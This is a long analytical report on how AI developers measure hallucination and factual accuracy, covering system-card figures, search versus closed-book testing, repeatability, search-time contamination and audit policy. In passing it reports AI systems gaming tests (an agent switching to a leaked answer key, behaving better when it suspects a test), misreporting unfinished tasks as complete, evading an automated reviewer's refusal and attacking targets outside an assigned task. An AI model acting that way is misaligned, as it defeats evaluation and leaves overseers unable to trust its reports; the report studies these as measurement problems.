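OpenAI warned readers that o3 did better here than in its own card because that card's figures were for o3 without browsing. Under the same conditions, the agent made more errors than o3. But in the GPT-5 card, o3 without the web gets 46% of SimpleQA questions wrong. Without the warning, anyone who compared that figure with the agent's 7.9% would wrongly conclude that the agent had eliminated five-sixths of o3's errors.

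The two o3 figures, 46% and 4.6%, imply that search removed nine-tenths of the errors, almost exactly the reduction for gpt-5-thinking on the same test. The two cards may have used different versions of o3, but that would hardly explain a tenfold change.

The percentages are shares of all questions, including those the agent did not answer, although OpenAI describes SimpleQA and PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. The agent's right and wrong answers on SimpleQA add up to 99.3%, so the remaining 0.7% must be questions it did not answer.

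The agent did worse than o3 on simple facts, even though it was built for thorough research. OpenAI looked into this and found cases where the agent's extra research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, for instance where Wikipedia may be inaccurate. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, so such flaws could in principle explain most of the 3.3-point gap between the agent and o3. But almost all of them would have to favor o3, and the agent also did worse on PersonQA.

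### Five measures of one improvement

The GPT-5 card is the most informative of the five on this subject, because it has results with search on, with search off and from real conversations. It also shows how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the reduction in errors from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, as OpenAI reported it or as its figures imply.

| What OpenAI counted | Search | Reduction in errors |
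|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Off | 13% |
| Wrong claims in ChatGPT conversations | On | 65% |
| ChatGPT replies with a major error | On | 78% |
| Wrong claims on LongFact and FActScore | On | More than 80% |
| Wrong claims on LongFact and FActScore | Off | More than 80% |

OpenAI could truthfully have advertised any of these figures. The faster model, gpt-5-main, shows a similar spread against GPT-4o, with about 10% fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA, 26% fewer wrong claims in conversations and 44% fewer replies with a major error.

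The low figure for SimpleQA seems to come from the kind of question it asks. Search does not explain it, since the reduction on LongFact and FActScore was above 80% even with browsing off. SimpleQA contains only questions that OpenAI's earlier models had trouble with. A model that has never learned an obscure fact can avoid an error only by abstaining, and gpt-5-thinking abstained just 5% of the time. In a long answer, by contrast, a model can leave out whatever it is unsure of without anyone noticing.

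### Astra and the errors that users reported

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, after removing identifying details. It counted how many of the new replies contained any error and how many repeated the flagged error. For example, if a user had flagged a reply that gave Claude Shannon's birth year as 1915, a new reply that correctly gave 1916 but wrongly said he grew up in Ohio would contain an error without repeating the flagged one.

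Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings. This should help ordinary users, because OpenAI reports that the lowest settings account for the vast majority of GPT-5.6 use.

Testing a model this way is useful because people really asked these questions, and they are hard enough to show progress even after scores on a test like SimpleQA with browsing are too high to improve much. Repeat errors are worth tracking separately because a user who has already corrected a mistake will be especially annoyed to see it again.

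But the selection distorts the results. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not production rates, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. Multiplying the error rate by the share of conversations that users flag would leave out every error that nobody noticed. Users can flag only what they recognize as false, so the test probably contains many mistakes about the user's own job or home town and few plausible errors about subjects the user was trying to learn.

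The selection can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally reliable models each give a false answer in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, with 40 conversations in common. If users flag all of the older model's errors and those 100 conversations become the test, the older model fails on 100 and the newer one on 40, so the newer model appears to make 60% fewer errors. In practice the bias would be smaller, because the older model would get some of the questions right on a second try. The bias also depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol, and OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models".

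The hallucination section does not state whether Astra could search during the test. If Astra could search, the improvement may come from better searching, and a company that uses it without a search tool can't assume it will get the same improvement. If search was off, the result has little bearing on ChatGPT, where browsing is on by default. The section has no result identified as closed-book, so a developer who needs one has to rely on an outside tester such as Artificial Analysis.

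### Anthropic's tests from memory

Anthropic has consistently reported factual accuracy without search. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic, which checks whether a model can use a fact learned in one language to answer a question in another. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

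By September 2026, this part of the card had only one test left. Anthropic ran the public part of AA-Omniscience on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and reported a net score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) of 0.57. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Mythos 5.1 had a similar net score to Mythos 5, but it abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Since the net score barely changed, the numbers of additional right and wrong answers must have been about equal. The model would have appeared to improve if the card had reported only accuracy, and to get worse if it had reported only errors. OpenAI argues that adding a few tests that account for uncertainty is not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. A guess lowers the expected net score if it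 is less than 50% likely to be right, but a developer of medical software might want a much heavier penalty for wrong answers.

Anthropic says it tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying capabilities, and Fable to match what the general public gets. It ran all of its honesty tests on Mythos, so the 0.57 is a score for the model's weights. Fable's filters and fallback models may change the result slightly, even with search off.

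The card contains some evidence about hallucination with tools, but under other headings. Anthropic's audit using simulated conversations includes a score for *input hallucination*, or inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 improved on previous models on this score, and it was also less likely to report an unfinished task as complete. Like the audit's other scores, these aren't percentages of replies.

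Anthropic also tests Claude with search, but in the chapter on capabilities, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and DRACO, a test of deep research. These tests are designed to show how much a model can do. But a buyer who wants to know how often Claude is wrong after a search needs the share of answers that were false and the share in which Claude reported that it had not found the answer.

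The company already makes this kind of comparison for another risk. It tested how Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests on claude.ai, its chat product, and found that the safety instructions in the product's system prompt improved their responses. For Opus 5, it compared claude.ai directly with the API. Repeating that comparison with factual questions, and with search switched on for the product, would show how the deployed system's error rate differs from the model's.

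Anthropic has since published two more cards, one for Opus 5.5 on September 22 and one for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a section-by-section review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), indicates that the second card again covers honesty. Closed-book results from Artificial Analysis imply net scores of 48 for Opus 5.5 and about 67 for Fable 5.2, on a scale where Mythos 5.1's result would be 57. These scores are not comparable enough to rank the three models, because Anthropic used only the public questions and published its result in September, while Artificial Analysis made its test harder in October.

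### What Google publishes outside its model cards

A developer may also report factuality outside a card. Google published a short card when it released Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, that card described many safety tests without giving their results. He contrasted it with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5, though he complained that Anthropic had withheld some results too.

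But Google DeepMind's FACTS Leaderboard has separate scores for Gemini 3 Pro on recall, grounding and search, which is more than most of the cards above provide. Google's own card doesn't include these scores.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether Anthropic's models or OpenAI's make fewer false statements. A model can get Mythos 5.1's net score of 0.57 by answering 57% of questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by never abstaining and getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Mythos 5.1's share of wrong answers could therefore be anything from zero to 21.5%, unless the reader measures the bars in Anthropic's chart. OpenAI's 4.2% hallucination rate for Astra falls inside that range. Even if Mythos 5.1's exact rate were known, the two rates would be hard to compare because the companies asked different questions and may have divided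 by different totals.

Scores for long answers also depend on how the developer treats length. On HealthBench, the physicians' test of medical answers, longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI deducts points from answers over 2,000 characters and adds some to shorter ones. On the hardest version of the test, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 33.8 to 31.1 before this adjustment and trailed by 31.5 to 33.1 after it. OpenAI published both sets of scores and the average length of the answers, so readers can see the reversal. Without the lengths, they could not tell whether a developer had lowered its per-claim error rate by making the model more accurate or by making it write more sentences that are unlikely to be wrong.

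*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's account of honesty, in which "truthfulness" means asserting only what one believes to be true. Evans and colleagues call that honesty, so a model that sincerely repeats a common misconception is truthful by Anthropic's definition but not by theirs.

Tables that compare several companies' models often combine results from different testers. Anthropic notes that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, although it ran some of the tests itself. Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids this problem but creates another. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) criticizes Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5, which compares the model with the company's previous one. He does not accuse the page of dishonesty, but objects that Anthropic produced both sets of figures and that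 no customer can check them.

### Should developers test with search or without it?

The best argument for closed-book tests is that they measure the model alone. If a model gets better at a closed-book test with fixed questions and settings, the weights have probably improved, whereas a better search-enabled score may be due to changes in the model, the search engine or the web. This matters more when releases are frequent. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 42 days after Opus 4.7, and released Opus 5.5 within 60 days of Opus 5, by Maier's count. Closed-book scores also apply directly to the many programs that call a model through the API without a search tool.

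A browsing model can also find a test's answers online, so it may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI calls this contamination and left browsing models out of some of the charts in the ChatGPT agent card because of it. Anthropic includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam in an appendix, presumably of sites that might contain the answers.

Contamination is a less serious objection when a test is about facts than when it measures whether a model can solve, say, a biology problem by itself. ChatGPT is supposed to look up facts such as the date of an award. The only illegitimate source is a page that reproduces the test with its answers, and a developer can block such pages and publish a list of them.

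The main argument for search-enabled tests is that most chatbot users get a chatbot that can search. A closed-book score is a poor guide to that product, as the changes in ranking on HalluHard showed. ChatGPT agent and o3 belong to the same family and both could browse, yet the agent's error rate was 1.7 times o3's on SimpleQA and 1.8 times o3's on PersonQA. So even a search-enabled score for a model may not hold for a related agent, and each agent needs its own tests. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a separate card in 2025, but covers its newer dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra, in an appendix to the Astra model's card.

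Developers can choose to report whichever test, with or without search, makes their model look better. A model with poor recall and a good search tool looks best with search on, while one that readily declines to answer may look best with search off. Publishing both results for the same questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, prevents this. It takes little more than one additional run, and the difference between the results is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for search.

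### What two cards need in common

If developers published how many questions a model got right, partly right and wrong, and how many it abstained on, readers could calculate every other rate themselves, and much of the confusion over denominators would disappear. On SimpleQA without search, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, and abstained on the other 5%. These figures give a per-question rate of 40%, a per-miss rate of 89%, an error rate on attempted questions of 42% and a net score of 15.

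The table lists the fields a card would need at a minimum and what the hallucination sections of the two September 2026 cards contain.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version tested | GPT-6 Astra | Final version of Mythos 5.1 |
| Reasoning effort | Several settings | Not stated |
| System prompt, filters and fallback | Not stated | Mythos rather than Fable, so without Fable's stricter filters; prompt not stated |
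| Search on or off, with the search service and any blocked sites | Not stated | Off |
| Where the questions come from | Conversations that users had flagged | Public part of AA-Omniscience |
| Number of questions | Not stated | Not stated, but outsiders can count them |
| Right, wrong, partly right and abstained | Two error rates only | Net score, with a chart of right, wrong and abstained |
| Number of claims per answer, for long answers | Not stated | Does not apply |
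| Who or what graded the answers, and how often people agreed | Not stated | Not stated |

The margin of error depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions, a measured error rate of 10% could easily mean a true rate of 5% or 16%, while with 3,000 it is accurate to within about one point. If two developers use graders of different strictness, that alone may explain the difference between their published rates.

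Filling in every row would let a reader see why two results differ, but not which model is more accurate, unless both developers used the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have come close. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA and Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on SimpleQA Verified, both without search. But SimpleQA Verified contains only some of the original questions, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

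## Can a result be repeated when the web and the product change?

A tester who asks the same product the same 1,000 questions a month later will almost certainly get a different error rate. At least eight things can vary between the two runs, and an outsider can control only some of them.

| What can change | Example | Can an outsider hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model picks its words partly at random | No, but repeated runs show how much it matters |
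| Weights | The developer puts a new model behind an old name | Yes for open-weight models, otherwise only if the developer keeps dated versions available |
| System prompt | A new instruction asks for shorter answers | Yes through an API, not in a consumer app |
| Router and fallback | A user runs out of allowance and gets a smaller model | Usually through an API, not in a consumer app |
| Serving software | A fault sends requests to wrongly configured servers | Only on the tester's own hardware |
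| Search index and ranking | A page drops from third place to twelfth | Only by replacing the product's search engine |
| Live pages | A publisher corrects or deletes an article | Only by saving a copy |
| Grader | A new version of the judge model is stricter | Yes, with the same version and the same evidence |

A tester who uses the API controls more of these than one who uses the app, but the results then describe the API rather than the app.

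### How large a difference can chance produce?

Suppose a system gets 10% of 1,000 questions wrong. If the tester drew another 1,000 questions of the same kind, the error rate would typically move by about √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, which is its standard error. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or 1.34 points. About 95% of the differences produced by chance alone fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, or ±2.6 points, so a rise from 10% to 12% could be due to chance.

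Asking the same questions in both runs narrows the range. Much of the chance in the first calculation comes from which questions the tester happened to draw, and that part cancels when the questions are the same. Only the questions whose result changed still matter. Let *b* be the share that the system got wrong only in the first run, *c* the share it got wrong only in the second, and *n* the number of questions. The difference between the runs is *c* − *b*, and its standard error is:

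√[(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²) / *n*]

Suppose the system got 80 questions wrong in both runs, 20 only in the first and 40 only in the second. The error rate has again risen from 10% to 12%, but the range is now ±1.5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate had not changed and the system had got 20 questions wrong only in the first run and 20 only in the second, the range would have been ±1.2 points. Independent runs would need 4,500 questions each to get a range that narrow. Pairing can show that something changed, but not which of the eight things changed.

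Reporting the best of several runs also biases the result upward. According to Forlini, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra states that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting. If a model averaged 90% correct on 1,000 questions at each of five settings, the best of five runs, one per setting, would be about one percentage point too high on average.

The same arithmetic applies to the change in Astra's published hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself. Chance could explain a difference of 2.2 points between independent runs only if the test had fewer than about 475 items, and the system card doesn't give the number of items. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and then returned to 12.2%. Since the two models'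 rates moved together, the cause was more likely something they shared, such as the grader or the settings, than chance in either run.

### When the name stays the same and the system does not

In August 2026 OpenAI had two models called GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once. OpenAI says that ChatGPT received a new version while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the one from July. An outside test of "GPT-5.6 Sol" from August could describe either. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) had already cited *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) as evidence that a hosted model can change without its users being told.

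Answers can also get worse while the weights stay the same. In September 2025 Anthropic traced a wave of complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults in the software and hardware that run its models. InfoQ (2025) reports that a wrong setting corrupted the output of some servers, and that a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the third fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers in early August. After the company changed how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

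If misrouting had doubled an error rate of 10%, the overall rate in that worst hour would have risen by 1.6 points. A tester comparing two independent runs of 1,000 questions could not have distinguished that rise from chance. The results would also have depended on where the tester bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. The errors also came in clusters, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. The usual formulas assume that errors are independent, so they would have made a test of long conversations look more precise than it was.

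Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three product changes, which involved reasoning effort, a caching bug and the system prompt. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so a tester using the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were getting worse answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's internal tests nor its employees' own use of the product caught any of the three.

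The harness, the set of software tools through which a model works, can affect a result more than any of these faults. Forlini reports that Astra scored 63% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one. Repeating a test with tools therefore requires the same harness as well as the same model.

### Does a hosted model match its published weights?

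Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model. A company may store the weights at lower precision to save money (quantization), add a hidden statistical mark to the text, or set the model up wrongly. Gao and colleagues devised a test that detects such changes from the answers alone.

The tester sends the same prompts, usually 25 of them, to the hosted model and to a copy running the published weights, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. A program then compares the answers to each prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which they have the same character. If the two sources are really the same model, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from one source. The test statistic is:

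*D* = (average match within the first set) + (average match within the second set) − 2 × (average match across the sets)

For example, if answers match at 20 positions on average within each set but at only 14 across the sets, *D* is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. For identical models, *D* would be close to zero. To judge whether 12 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate *D* each time. If almost none of the shuffled values reaches 12, the sources differ.

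In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 hosted versions of four of Meta's Llama models, from nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The researchers state that they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

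A difference does not show that the hosted model is worse. On a set of coding tasks, *D* correlated only moderately with the gap in accuracy. The test can also miss changes. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, it detected quantization and watermarking in a median of 77% of trials.

Outsiders can't check an API against the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, but they can compare its answers with its earlier ones, or a reseller's answers with those of the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official APIs with "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One provider's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that were statistically distinguishable from OpenAI's on two sets of questions. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify a provider, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

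The method works poorly for search products. Their answers change whenever the retrieved pages change, so a large *D* would not show that anyone had changed the model.

### When the agent finds the answer key

When an agent finds a test's answers online while taking the test, researchers call it *search-time contamination*, to distinguish it from cases where a model saw the answers during training.

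In mid-2025, the data company Scale AI checked whether three of Perplexity's search agents had retrieved a copy of the test they were taking from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025, *Search-Time Data Contamination*). This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found an uploaded copy of the test and switched to the answer listed there.

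The contaminated questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the total score on Humanity's Last Exam would change by only about half a point. The effect was smaller on SimpleQA, where two of the agents got every contaminated question right. That was about seven points better than on the other questions, and it adds less than a tenth of a point to the overall score.

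These figures are a lower bound because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses containing the test's name. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below their normal level. Some of the later pages were probably copies or discussions of the test, and others may have been ordinary pages with useful facts. Either way, the score depended on when the tester ran the search. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's previews.

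The usual defenses are weak. Test makers add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the test from training data, but some people removed it before re-uploading the tests. Requiring users to log in before downloading a test doesn't stop them from posting copies elsewhere.

Later measurements showed much more leakage on older medical tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight agent on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer. Its running answer was right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after. Retrieving a page that only named the test did not reliably help.

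How often an agent finds leaked answers is a poor guide to how much they raise its score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam-based set. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have added much. Wang and colleagues also report inflation of up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although by their own count the agent found an explicit answer to only three of 149, which could have raised the score by two points at most.

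Contamination also depends on which sources the search tool covers and where the test questions come from. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Finding the article behind a question may be good research for an agent that is supposed to look things up, so a tester has to decide in advance which pages count as cheating.

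### Revisions to the GPT-6 Astra card

Developers also revise figures after publishing them. The GPT-6 Astra card's change log has entries dated September 9, 22 and 29, 2026. On September 22, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, the medical test, because a wrong setting had affected the first run. The old scores are not in the log, so a reader needs an archived copy of the card to see how much the error changed them.

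On the same day OpenAI added results from slightly updated versions of five alignment tests. This shows how far a small change to a test can move the score of an existing model:

| Test | Model | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 7.3% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 59.6% |

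The results of the broken-search test changed more. In the original card, Sol's rate of failing to admit that search was unavailable was ten times Astra's. The appendix of September 29 gives failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 50. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. When one rate is close to zero, changing it by a few points can multiply the ratio, so the two percentages are much more informative than the ratio.

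OpenAI warns readers not to compare the card's main safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models. A reader who takes GPT-5.6 Sol's score from one card and Astra's from another may be comparing different tests as well as different models. A change log lets someone who cited a figure find out that OpenAI has replaced it, but it does not make the scores comparable. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should also report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

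### Ways to make a result repeatable

Each remedy fixes some of the sources of change and leaves others open:

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen collection | Pages, index and ranking | Replaces the product's own search |
| Cached pages | The text of pages already opened | A new run may request pages that nobody saved |
| Date limit on search | Excludes pages published later | Depends on correct dates |
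| Saved search traces | The record of what happened | Allows checking but not a rerun |
| Fresh questions | Keeps answers out of memory and off answer sites | Each batch may differ in difficulty |
| Continuous monitoring | The questions and the schedule | Shows when results changed but not why |

A frozen collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, gives the most control over what a system can find. Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents in a comparison search the same closed environment. But such a test leaves out the company's own search engine, which is a large part of what a user gets.

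Cached pages and date limits stay closer to the live web. A cache works well for regrading old answers, but a newer model will write different queries and may request a page that the cache doesn't have. A date limit is easy to apply where the search service offers one, but Perplexity's date filter relies on the dates recorded for each page, and Han and colleagues note that it may miss undated pages. A date limit also can't restore the earlier version of a page that its publisher has since rewritten.

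A search trace lists the queries, the addresses, the pages the agent opened and the text it used, so an outsider can check whether the agent found a leaked answer. Most commercial systems show only the final text and its links, according to Wang and colleagues. But publishing traces can spread the test's answers to more sites. Han and colleagues released their logs anyway, and asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed. They acknowledge that removing the copies may make their result harder to reproduce.

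The HalluHard judge grades answers by searching the live web, so it may count a real citation as invented if the publisher has since deleted the page. Changing judges could also move a score by several points, because the three that Fan and colleagues tested differed by up to about six points in their agreement with human readers. A tester can avoid confusion by saving every answer with the pages the judge read and regrading the old answers whenever the judge changes.

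A frozen test gets easier as its answers enter the training data of newer models. Fresh questions address this problem. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to test search, without searching at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Every agent scored below 2% on it from memory. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and BrowseComp rankings did not reliably predict the rankings on LiveBrowseComp.

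Using a new batch of questions makes comparisons less precise, because results can no longer be paired question by question. If a product's error rate rises from 10% to 15% between batches, the second batch may just have been harder. Running one unchanged open-weight system on every batch gives a rough correction, because its error rate should rise too if the questions are harder.

Continuous monitoring repeats the same questions and lets everything else vary. Full Fact tested chatbots this way every day, and the title of its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes the kind of change a single audit would miss. Daily results can show roughly when a product changed, and a user can compare that date with announced updates. But with only 22 questions, one changed answer moves the daily rate by 4.5 percentage points.

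### Repeatable tests and real use

The more a tester holds the web and the product constant, the less the test resembles ordinary use. A frozen collection of web pages works well for testing whether a new model reads evidence better than the old one. It can't show how a product handles a false story that spread this morning, because it has no pages about the story. Testing that requires the live web, so nobody will be able to repeat the exact run.

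OpenAI's replay of past Codex tasks with simulated tools was a compromise between the two, because it produced matched pairs without touching real systems. The simulation was imperfect, though. A judge model asked to pick the real run from each pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, repeating the simulation can give the same misleading result each time.

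A developer can learn more by saving every page from a live test and replaying those pages later. Suppose a product gets 10% of answers wrong in March and 14% in June, with the same questions and grader. The developer then gives the June system the pages from March. If it gets 13% wrong, most of the increase came from the model, the prompt or the serving software. If it gets 11% wrong, most of it came from the search engine or the web. The split is approximate because the replay lacks any pages that only the June system would have opened.

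Outside testers can't make a consumer app read saved pages, but they can run the same questions on the same day through the app, through the developer's API with a fixed prompt, and through an open-weight model with a frozen collection of pages. If only the app's error rate changes between rounds, the cause is probably in the product or its search. If all three error rates change, the tester should check the grader first, since it may be the only thing the three setups share.

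## Should audits and regulation examine model weights or whole deployments?

Auditors and regulators have to decide whether a finding or rule covers the weights, the finished product or the company behind both. Most writers on AI audits were concerned with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their arguments may not apply to false answers.

Three cases illustrate the differences. The first is an open-weight model that a stranger downloads and turns into an advice service without telling anyone. The second is a search assistant that a company runs on its own model, with an index that changes daily. The third is a retailer's customer-service chatbot. The retailer rents the model from another firm, writes the chatbot's instructions and supplies the documents about refunds.

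### Why test the deployment?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that safety depends largely on "the context and the environment" in which someone deploys the model. Its main example is a phishing email, which tries to get the reader to click a harmful link. The text may be ordinary because the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so the only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

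Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did. A propagandist could have a perfectly truthful model summarize real news stories and add the misleading context separately, so a test that counted the model's false statements would find none.

The essay is mainly about misuse, though, and it leaves aside harm to people who rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "studying models makes sense" for understanding those harms. That exception now looks too broad, because adding search reversed the ranking of two models on HalluHard. Users of a search product can therefore choose the wrong model if they rely on a study of the models alone.

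A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right for truthfulness. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when a tool had failed, which could benefit every product built on the model, but only the operator of a search product can keep its index up to date.

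*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) goes further than testing the product. It argues that "context determines whether a given capability may cause harm", and adds two layers to the usual tests of what a model can do, one for how people interact with the system and one for its effects on society. If an assistant gives the wrong birth year for Claude Shannon, an evaluator would also need evidence beyond the transcripts to find out whether users believed it or checked the link, and whether the error spread to other websites.

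### Why look inside the model?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only ask the model questions and read its replies. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to see what it is capable of. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents about training and deployment, including the developer's own test results.

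*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. This access gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

The most useful evidence for explaining a false answer is often a log of the text that reached the model, rather than the replies or the weights. Magesh and colleagues, for example, would have needed such a log to explain why Lexis+ AI cited a tax case in its bankruptcy answer. White-box access matters more for assessing honesty than for false answers. Anthropic's researchers relied on it to investigate why Claude Opus 4.5 left out the fake news reports.

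The other argument for examining the model is that its faults spread to every product built on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety improvements made "upstream", by the model's developer, improve many applications downstream. Suppose 1,000 products each give a million answers a year. A better model that lowered the share of false answers from 5% to 4% would prevent 10 million false answers a year, while an audit that halved the errors of a single product would prevent 25,000. This assumes that every product gets the full improvement, but products that already correct many of the model's errors by searching will gain less.

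### Several layers, or the whole company?

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) recommends three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, a model audit tests the model before release, and an application audit tests a product built on it. It argues that these provide effective assurance only "when coordinated". For example, if a model audit found that a model rarely declines to answer, the auditor of a product that uses it would know to test what happens when a search returns nothing useful.

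*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should focus on the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. It criticizes laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the limit in a vetoed California bill, although it could beat many leading models at coding. The paper also criticizes laws that regulate uses of AI. Under a Texas bill, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

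Their alternative could apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. The comparison fits search products well, since Anthropic's server faults in 2025 made answers worse while the weights stayed the same.

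Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. The same problem would arise if a high hallucination rate triggered extra rules. A developer could avoid the rules by not running the test, or by choosing the denominator that gives the lowest rate.

In January, Miles Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal of 2026, which applies similar reasoning to audits. Its many listed authors include Casper, Ball and Ramakrishnan, though being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. The same month, Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of the leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

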